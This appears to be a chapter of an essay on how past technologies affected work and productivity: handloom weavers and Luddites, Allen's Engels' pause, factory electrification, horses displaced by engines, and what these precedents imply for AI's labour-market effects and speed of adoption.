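Weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. They earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Much of the evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

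Power looms can't have caused all of the fall in weavers' pay, since they wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Overcrowding in the trade probably mattered too, because the number of weavers kept growing while their pay fell. Later, when power looms dominated, weavers who stayed in the trade worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Some disliked factory discipline, but few had better options. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming.

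The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labour did, nobody would need labour. The MIT Stone Center (2026) says he changed his mind because he saw the weavers' collapse at first hand. Acemoglu and Johnson think this is likely, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, but they know of no single moment that converted him. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors give the chapter a milder reading, in which Ricardo still expected the demand for labour to recover in the long run.

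### The Luddites

The most famous resistance to machines came largely from other textile trades, such as the framework-knitters of the Midlands, who made stockings, and the croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. In the 1810s they broke machines at night, usually in bands of fewer than a dozen. A poster from early 1812 offered £200 for information about armed and masked men who had entered a house near Nottingham and destroyed five stocking frames. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

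Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* attributes the Luddites' defeat to their small numbers. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but active Luddites never exceeded the low thousands. They were mainly skilled workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships, whereas most people gained from cheaper cloth. The article predicts that opponents of AI will lose for the same reason, because cheaper legal advice would please more people than it would hurt.

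The Luddites' small numbers can't fully explain their defeat, since the government sent soldiers against them and hanged some of them. The article also cites the large majorities in Parliament for the measures against the Luddites, but fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, so those majorities are weak evidence of public opinion. Discontent went well beyond the Luddites. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and troops attacked the crowd in the Peterloo Massacre. In the early 1830s farm labourers in the "Captain Swing" riots destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. By contrast, the lawyers, doctors and writers now worried about AI have votes and considerable influence over politics and the media, as the article acknowledges.

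### Engels' pause

To see whether most workers did better than the weavers, economic historians compare the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for prices, with output per worker. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who had described the condition of England's working class in 1845.

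Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New technology made each worker more productive, which in his model has the same effect as adding workers, and so required more capital, including mills, machines, houses and streets. Employers could seldom substitute labour for capital, so capital became scarce and earned high returns. The profit rate rose from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

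Workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from people who owned property. Allen estimated the relation as

$$\frac{I}{Y} = 0.138\,\phi_T + 0.196\,\phi_K,$$

where $I/Y$ is the share of output invested, $\phi_T$ the share of income going to landowners and $\phi_K$ the share going to profits. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landowners about a seventh. With Allen's income shares for the 1790s, the equation gives investment of 7.6 per cent of output. With his shares for the 1850s it gives 10.4 per cent. In this account inequality eventually cured itself, because larger profits paid for the missing capital, and once there was enough of it wages rose with productivity.

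Population growth made the shortage worse. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But wages rose after 1860 while the population kept growing just as fast, so he concludes that population growth alone cannot hold wages down.

### Which prices?

Crafts accepts that workers' living standards rose slowly but denies that they lost much of their share of national income. The two claims are compatible because they require different price indexes. Suppose a weaver earns ten shillings a week, the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. A weaver who spends the whole wage on bread is no better off, but the employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage.

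To measure living standards, one divides wages by the cost of what workers buy. To find labour's share of income, one has to divide them by the price of everything the country produces:

$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L},$$

where $w$ is the money wage, $L$ the number of workers, $Y$ real output and $p$ the average price of output. Exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper, so the two measures of prices moved apart.

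| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Wages at workers' prices | Wages at output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8 per cent in 1800 and calculates 59.2 per cent for 1840. With wages adjusted for the prices workers paid, the same formula gives about 51 per cent. Allen, whose figure for 1840 was 49 per cent, had to use those prices in 2009 because nobody had yet published annual estimates of output prices. In Crafts's version, profits still grew from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners.

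He also corrected Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46 per cent to 39. Estimates of the growth in living standards between 1780 and 1840 vary even more, from Allen's 12 per cent to Gregory Clark's 46.5 per cent. Allen had already argued that Clark's index had weaknesses and that using it would shrink the pause but not eliminate it. The finding that wages lagged behind output for some decades is therefore fairly secure, unlike the claim that workers lost income to capitalists.

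Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor example of a traumatic labour-market shock. Before 1830 productivity grew by a little under 0.4 per cent a year, and only a few industries changed much. He does not dispute that weavers were ruined, but he thinks a small average gain in living standards was a good result, since in earlier centuries such rapid population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution provides less support for fears about AI, but also less reassurance, because the fact that workers as a whole adapted to a slow change is little evidence that they could adapt to a fast one.

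### How adaptation came, and when

Some new work appeared early. Crafts cites figures showing that lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson date the change later, with new kinds of work becoming important from the railway age of the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the number of clerks could grow without much new work appearing for weavers in Lancashire.

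Workers also adapted by moving to towns. Bank of England tables show Manchester growing from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. In the 1860s, however, life expectancy at birth was only 33 years in large towns, compared with 46.5 in the countryside. Emigration grew in the later nineteenth century, when millions of Britons left for North America and Australasia. Allen thinks this raised wages at home, though less than the growth of capital did.

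Political and social reform took decades. The last column counts from 1805, when weavers' pay peaked.

| Change | Year | Years after 1805 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament lifts the ban on trade unions | 1824 | 19 |
| Inspectors begin to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills | 1833 | 28 |
| Ten-hour day for women and young people in textile mills | 1847 | 42 |
| Many working men in towns gain the vote | 1867 | 62 |
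| Local boards begin to provide elementary schools | 1870 | 65 |
| Unions gain secure legal status | 1871 | 66 |
| School attendance becomes compulsory in England and Wales | 1880 | 75 |

A weaver who was 20 in 1805 would have been 82 when many working men gained the vote. The timing of the reforms also bears on why wages rose. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that gains reach workers only if they have the power to claim them, and early nineteenth-century workers had little. Yet average wages began to rise in the 1830s or 1840s, before most of these reforms, so votes and public schools cannot have started the rise, though they may have helped to sustain it. The timing fits Allen's explanation better. His model does not require unions, elections or more schooling, and schooling hardly increased during the Industrial Revolution. But more capital did not automatically bring shorter hours and safer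 mills, and Parliament had to legislate for them.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a list of tasks. They call it displacement when machines take over tasks people used to do, and reinstatement when new tasks are created in which people have the advantage. Automation also makes goods cheaper and people richer, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do, as cheap yarn did for weaving. Whether wages rise depends on the net effect of all three.

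Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each earning an equal share of income, and people do 60 of them. Output is worth 100, so workers earn 60. Machines then take over 12 of the workers' tasks, and output rises by 10 per cent.

| | Tasks done by people | Labour's share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 100 | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| After machines take over 12 tasks | 48 of 100 | 48% | 110 | 52.8 |
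| People do 30 new tasks | 78 of 130 | 60% | 110 | 66 |
| Machines do the 30 new tasks | 48 of 130 | 37% | 110 | 40.6 |

With the same number of workers throughout, automation cuts the average wage by 12 per cent even though the economy has grown. If people do the 30 new tasks, labour's share recovers and wages end up 10 per cent higher than at the start. If machines do them, wages drop by about a third, and output would have to be over 60 per cent higher than at the start just to bring them back. (These figures are invented, and output stays at 110 only to keep the comparison simple.)

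In this theory, new tasks arise partly because firms profit from creating them. As Allen summarises it, the firms that develop technology choose between automating old tasks and creating complex new ones for people, depending on which is more profitable. When automation pushes wages down, creating work for people becomes more profitable. This correction works only if people can do the new tasks more cheaply than machines can.

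### Will the work come back again?

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the IMF's magazine, argues for continuity with past transitions. Over two centuries, machines have led to jobs that nobody had imagined, such as telephone operator and software designer, rather than leaving fewer and fewer people in work. Kishtainy also points out that much of the economy is physical, so to take it over completely, AI would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. He adds that governments now have tools for influencing the economy that early nineteenth-century governments lacked.

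The record is strong evidence against expecting mass unemployment merely because a machine has taken over some tasks, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI. Telephone operators and programmers had jobs because the machines of their day could not do that work. If an AI system can learn a new cognitive task as quickly as a person and do it for less, inventing the task creates no job. The last row of the numerical example shows this case, which would be a break of response.

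Capital accumulation, Allen's other route to higher wages, may also stop raising them. It raised wages in Victorian Britain because mills and railways needed people to run them. In the growth models with AI labour described earlier, investors can use capital to add AI workers, so more capital need not make human workers scarce. Higher wages could then persist in jobs that still need a person, which might include physical work for a while. How much this protects workers depends on what robots can do, which the definition of advanced AI leaves open.

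Even if new work appears for people, a transition that takes ten years instead of fifty leaves workers far less time to retrain or move, and they cannot wait for their children to enter a different trade. A delay as long as the one Acemoglu and Johnson describe before new tasks became widespread would be hard to bear if workers were displaced all at once. However, today's rich countries already have elections, public schools and legal unions, so they would not have to spend another 60 years creating them. They would still have to agree on how to use them.

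Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome also depends on what developers choose to build. In a summary of their argument, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative notes that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected. Workers are more likely to gain if AI creates new tasks for them, and even then they need bargaining power. Kishtainy gives the examples of teaching and medicine, where AI that tailored lessons or treatment to each person might require more teachers and doctors. That hope is plausible for present systems but less so for advanced AI, because a system that can design an individual lesson might also be able to teach it.

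### Evidence from jobs so far

Data on present AI systems show little sign of a general collapse in employment, but there are signs of trouble in particular groups. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from a large American payroll company to track employment by age and occupation. They compare workers in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks with workers in less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

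In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale used the US government's monthly household survey to measure how fast the whole mix of occupations had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared this with the years when computers and the internet arrived. It found no discernible disruption. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.

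These results can both be right. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of all workers, a 19 per cent shortfall among them amounts to less than 0.4 per cent of total employment, which would barely show up in a measure of the whole workforce. The Federal Reserve researchers' estimate of 500,000 missing programming jobs covers only one occupation and depends heavily on what they assumed would have happened without AI.

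None of these designs can fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates and the end of the tech hiring boom. The payroll study comes closest because it can compare workers of different ages and occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. It can't remove the effect of a shock unrelated to AI that falls mainly on junior staff in jobs exposed to AI.

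Job counts alone can mislead, as the case of the handloom weavers shows. There were more weavers than ever in 1820, although their weekly pay had fallen by almost 60 per cent since 1806. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their rates could fall at once. Employers today are more likely to hire fewer beginners than to cut salaries. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found this pattern in the first version of their 2025 study, with employment adjusting much more than pay.

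## Electric power in factories

How much time workers have to adapt to AI depends partly on how quickly firms reorganise around it. People who expect reorganisation to take decades usually cite the electrification of American factories. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Whether AI will take as long depends on what caused that forty-year delay.

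The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. He dated the electric lamp to 1879 and Thomas Edison's first central power stations to 1881, though Gould's *Electric Light and Power* (1946) says the New York station opened in 1882. By 1899, 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the horsepower driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

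### From one motor to a thousand

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long iron or steel shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

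In the first electric factories, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, was driving 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the weaving floor worked as before. A shoe factory in Maine still ran its shafts this way in 1962.

During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then shut down one department while another worked overtime. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of those costs.

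The final step was to put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. At first most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines. A motor shared by a group only had to meet the group's average load, but a machine's own motor had to meet that machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

Electric driving paid because it let factories remove the shafts. Managers could now place machines in the order the work moved through them, and overhead cranes could travel where belts had been. The roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Such reports probably came mostly from enthusiasts, but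 the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, who was buying motors rather than selling them, said he would have installed them even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

### Why the gain came in the 1920s

Devine's figures show how late the gain came. The two productivity columns are indexes in which 1879 is 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory horsepower | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
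|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent in the decade to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next. Capital productivity had been falling for forty years before it began to rise. It fell partly because many owners had added motors but kept their shafts, so they were paying for two systems at once.

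David's main explanation for the delay is that the old steam-powered factories still worked. Replacing them was unprofitable, so the new design spread largely as firms built new factories. Architects and electrical engineers also had to work out how to apply it, one industry and one town at a time, and toolmakers had to redesign machines they had always built for belts.

Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909 factories generated 64 per cent of the electricity their motors used, but by 1919 they were buying most of it from utilities, whose real prices had fallen sharply. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, identifies finance as a further obstacle. It finds large gains for the factories that electrified. Because better-run factories may have been more likely to electrify, the study follows the same textile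 mills over time to separate the effect of electricity from that of good management. Many owners went without electricity despite the gains, which suggests that a failure of imagination does not fully explain the delay.

Some delay would have occurred anyway. Suppose that a redesigned factory needs a fraction $k$ less labour and capital for the same output, and that such factories produce a share $s$ of all output. Average productivity, compared with a world of old factories, is then $1/(1-ks)$, and it grows at the rate

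$$\frac{k}{1-ks}\cdot\frac{ds}{dt}.$$

If $s$ follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50 per cent, but the first factor makes productivity growth peak slightly later. With $k = 0.3$, the peak comes when $s$ is about 54 per cent. Electricity's share of horsepower was close to that in 1919, although horsepower is only a rough stand-in for output from redesigned factories.

Electricity was only part of the cause of the surge. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David had earlier estimated that growth in motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. David and Wright also emphasise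 the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped make hourly wages 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices after 1920 than a decade before. Higher wages gave employers a new reason to use labour carefully just when a new kind of factory let them do it. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on luck, and it is a poor guide to how long any other technology will take.

Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, writes that David looked prescient when American productivity picked up in the 1990s. But that is only one success for his analogy, and the dynamo became a famous case because it eventually raised productivity. One would expect flat productivity figures early on whether or not a technology will eventually transform the economy.

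### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known use of the case in the debate about AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as something like a new species. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

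Their forecast separates invention (new methods, such as language models) from innovation (products built on them) and diffusion. Narayanan uses software as the example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and in the last stage, adaptation, software is tailored to each person. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a laboratory can release a better model every few months while the later stages move only as fast as organisations and laws change.

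Safety concerns slow diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields, and Prospect magazine reports two of their reasons. Hospitals have tried systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, but these often fail with real patients. Self-driving cars have taken much longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. The history of electric power in factories supports the organisational part of this argument well but the safety part less, because factory owners delayed electrification mainly over cost and a lack of know-how.

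Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may be transformative, and their argument does not depend on its capabilities ceasing to improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they maintain that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when a developer builds it. They also do not oppose all regulation. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

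The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also argued for continuity in September 2025, treating AI as a further stage of computing. That is a reasonable account of where AI comes from, but a technology that develops gradually out of computers can still end up doing something computers never did.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, similarly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal", though the later steps do not follow. The objection is fair for the factory case, which concerns speed and so bears on whether AI is a break of degree. Motors pursued no goals, so their slow spread is not evidence of how people would control a technology that does.

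### Could AI do the reorganising?

"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), by Scott Alexander and co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the forecast more directly. It argues that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. A hospital may spend years approving a diagnostic system, but a doctor with a phone can consult a chatbot immediately. The paper also argues that AI may do the work of reorganising. Factory owners had to wait while a generation of engineers learned to design for electricity, because dynamos could not do the design work. An AI system that did the engineers' work could shorten the wait, and developers could copy it to every firm at once.

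Private use of AI counts as adoption, but it resembles using an electric motor to turn a factory's old drive shaft. A doctor who consults a chatbot has not changed how the hospital books patients, divides work among staff or assigns blame for mistakes. David attributes the large gains to changes of that kind.

The second argument is stronger, especially for advanced AI, because it addresses one of the actual causes of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, and that they should. A better system can propose a new way of running a ward, but doctors would still have to watch real patients to learn whether it is safe, and the law would still determine who may sign a prescription. This answer works well for medicine but less well for advertising or bookkeeping, where a manager can try a change and drop it within a week. The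 word "should" also makes part of the answer a recommendation, which firms under pressure from rivals may not follow.

David's comparison of dynamos with computers suggests another reason for delay. Factories wear out, so every owner eventually has to build a new one and can choose a modern design, but a company's routines and records do not wear out in the same way, and it can keep an inefficient approval process for fifty years. However, Devine found that utilities had more success with firms building new plants than with firms that already generated their own power. Today's equivalent would be new companies that organise around AI from the start and take customers from established ones. If they can do that quickly, the slow pace of change at established firms matters less.

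### Use, output and capability so far

Consumers have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electric light. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that more than 800 million people were using it every week. This supports Alexander and his co-authors on individual use, though ChatGPT needed no new network, whereas houses had to be wired for electric light. Someone who asks one question a week also counts as a weekly user. Altman wrote in August 2025 that before GPT-5's release that month, fewer than 1 per cent of free users used the company's more capable "reasoning" models on a given day.

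The evidence from firms is different. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this result, but it could also occur if many of the projects were simply failing, and the survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

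Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software, where AI is furthest along. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding must be done in sequence with the other work behind a release, such as testing and deciding what to build, these figures are roughly what we would expect if coding had been a little over a third of the total work. This estimate is rough because 180 per cent is an upper figure. Software has few of the safety rules that slow medicine down, so this gap is good evidence for the organisational half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

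AI capabilities have improved far faster. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* also implied that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

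These measurements have serious limits. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model that succeeds only half the time would also be far too unreliable for most jobs. Most importantly, a time horizon describes what a model can do in a test, so it can grow quickly even if AI spreads slowly.

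The time horizon does bear on whether AI could do the reorganising. Redesigning a department takes months, much longer than any task METR has measured. But if the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in a little over a year. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or whether it would apply at all to tasks that involve persuading colleagues.

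### Comparing the speed of adoption

The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Comparing this with electrification requires a measure of speed that does not depend on how far adoption has gone, because a technology at 20 per cent adoption gains more percentage points a year than one at 2 per cent, even if both follow the same adoption curve.

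The usual S-shaped curve, the logistic, has such a measure. If $s$ is the share of adopters, then

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

rises by the same amount $r$ every year. For electric motors, going from 5 to 50 per cent in 20 years gives

$$r = \frac{\ln(0.50/0.50)-\ln(0.05/0.95)}{20} = \frac{0-(-2.94)}{20} \approx 0.15.$$

For AI in American firms, eight months is two thirds of a year, so

$$r = \frac{\ln(0.22/0.78)-\ln(0.18/0.82)}{2/3} = \frac{-1.27-(-1.52)}{2/3} \approx 0.38.$$

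On this measure AI is spreading about two and a half times as fast as electric motors did. At a steady 0.38 a year, AI would go from 5 to 50 per cent in just under eight years, compared with twenty for electric motors, and American firms would reach 50 per cent a little over three years after they reached 22. The estimate is uncertain, because rounding in the two percentages alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47, before counting any sampling error. The pace of electrification also changed, falling from about 0.18 a year in the decade to 1909 to 0.12 in the next, based on Devine's shares.

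The two series also measure different things. The electric series is a share of horsepower, so a large mill counts for far more than a small workshop. It also depends on how owners installed their motors. If one of ten factories, each with 100 horsepower of steam, switches to unit drive and needs six times the capacity, it will have 600 horsepower of motors, while the other nine have 900 of steam between them. Electricity's share of horsepower is then 40 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the factories have changed. The 53 per cent in 1919 may therefore correspond to far fewer than half of all factories.

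The share of firms using AI exaggerates its use in a different way, because a company can count as a user if a few employees draft letters with it. The share of work that people do with AI would be a closer match for horsepower. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are two years old and too low for today, but they show how far the share of people using AI can exceed the share of working hours it is used for.

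## Horses after the engine

Factories that replaced shafts and belts with electric motors still needed workers. The petrol engine, by contrast, left working horses with almost nothing to do, and no new kind of work appeared for most of them. That makes the horse the strongest precedent for a break of response. But for most of the nineteenth century, new machines had created more work for horses than they took away, so anyone predicting the end of the working horse would have been wrong for decades.

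### More railways, more horses

The railway between Liverpool and Manchester ruined the coaches on that route. Their number fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833, according to an economist's forum post, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. In 1831 a coach owner predicted the trade's "annihilation". But trains stopped at stations, and passengers and goods still needed carts and carriages to get to the door. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, quoted in *Horse Drawn Society* (2008), compared railways without them to stranded whales. The price one railway company paid for the same type of horse rose from £44 10s in 1867 to £54 17s five years later.

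Growing towns also needed more horse-drawn buses, trams and carriages, as Edgerton (2008) explains in *The Shock of the Old*. The Victorian Web reports that the number of horses in London rose from 11,000 in 1800 to 200,000 in 1900, and that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910. Horses were displaced from some work and then reinstated in other work, as workers are in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory.

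Horse numbers then fell. The English figures below come from Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, as quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The national American figures come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), and the Chicago figures from Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*.

| | Earlier count | Later count | Fall |
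|---|---|---|---|
| Working horses in England | 3.25 million (1901, the peak) | under 2 million (1924) | over 38% |
| Horses and mules on US farms | 26.7 million (1918, the peak) | under 3 million (1960) | about 89% |
| Horses off US farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 380,000 (1925) | 89% |
| Horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago | 46,662 (1916) | 329 (1950) | 99% |

American cities lost most of their horses in 15 years, while farms took about 40. Farms were slower because early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes how manufacturers adapted tractors to the remaining tasks one at a time. The Fordson, which Henry Ford introduced during the First World War, ploughed well but was too low and heavy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. International Harvester's Farmall of the mid-1920s could do that. Rubber tyres, available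 from 1932, made tractors better at hauling, and a small 1934 model suited farms that had only one horse or mule.

Until then, many farmers needed both horses and tractors. In 1940, 53 per cent of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had only a tractor. A tractor seller had assured farmers in a 1915 booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and this remained true for a generation.

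### Why no wage was low enough

Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that it would not have paid for the animal's feed. Suppose a tractor can do a horse's work for a year for $60, while the horse costs $50 to feed and $40 to look after. The farmer would lose money by keeping the horse even if it were free. (These prices are invented.)

Cheaper feed helped for a while. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But in the example, halving the feed bill only lowers the horse's cost to $65, still more than $60. Shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. Tractors also kept improving, and in 1922 Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395.

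Owners adjusted the number of horses to the demand for them. In the United States, relatively few displaced horses went to slaughter before the late 1940s, so the horse population must have fallen largely because farmers did not breed replacements. Slaughter was more common in Britain. An animal charity's report for 1952, cited in Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*, put the number of farm horses slaughtered since 1939 at 719,500. The number of human workers does not adjust to demand like this, so a comparable fall in demand for their work would lead to low pay or unemployment.

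### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, which made the human mind more valuable and raised wages. Computers were now replacing mental work too, so he expected human labour to lose its place as the main factor of production, as horses had lost theirs.

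Some economists held that workers who lose their jobs can always retrain and find others. Leontief thought this was no more certain than horses finding other work. He also argued that wage cuts could only delay replacement, just as feeding horses less oats could only have delayed the switch to tractors. Machines can keep getting cheaper, but wages must at least cover a worker's food.

He had also used horses as an example in 1979, in testimony to Congress that became *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, to show that output per worker is a peculiar measure. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse keeps rising until no horses are left. High average output is therefore a poor guide to what one more horse, or one more worker, is worth to an employer.

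Leontief's comparison failed as a forecast for his own time. American unemployment topped 10 per cent in 1982, when he was warning of a lasting rise, but it has mostly been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen. A horse trader in 1900, however, could have pointed to an even longer record of failed warnings. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), imagine such a trader denouncing the "lump of equine labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is only so much work for horses to do.

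The record could not show when a general substitute would arrive. One for horses was comparatively easy to build, since nearly all their work was pulling or carrying. People do a far wider range of things and can learn new trades, so a general substitute for them is much harder to build. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought in 2015 that machines were unlikely to replace human labour within a decade, and they were right. Their examples of human advantages included common sense, clearing a restaurant table, and forming goals and working out how to reach them. Present AI systems already do some of this goal-setting and planning.

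### The comparative-advantage reply

Economists have a standard answer to Leontief. Joel Mokyr and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that machines cannot have a comparative advantage in everything, so most workers should still have useful tasks. The first half of this is true by definition. Consider one person and one AI system that can each do two tasks:

| In one hour | Letters answered | or reports written |
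|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 12 |
| Person | 10 | 1 |

The AI system is better than the person at both answering letters and writing reports, but its lead is smaller in letters. Suppose a firm has 30 letters to answer every hour and can sell all the reports it writes. On its own, the AI system spends half an hour on the letters and writes six reports in the other half. If the person answers ten of the letters, the AI system finishes the rest in 20 minutes and has time to write eight reports. The person's help adds two reports to the firm's output, while spending the whole hour writing reports would have added only one.

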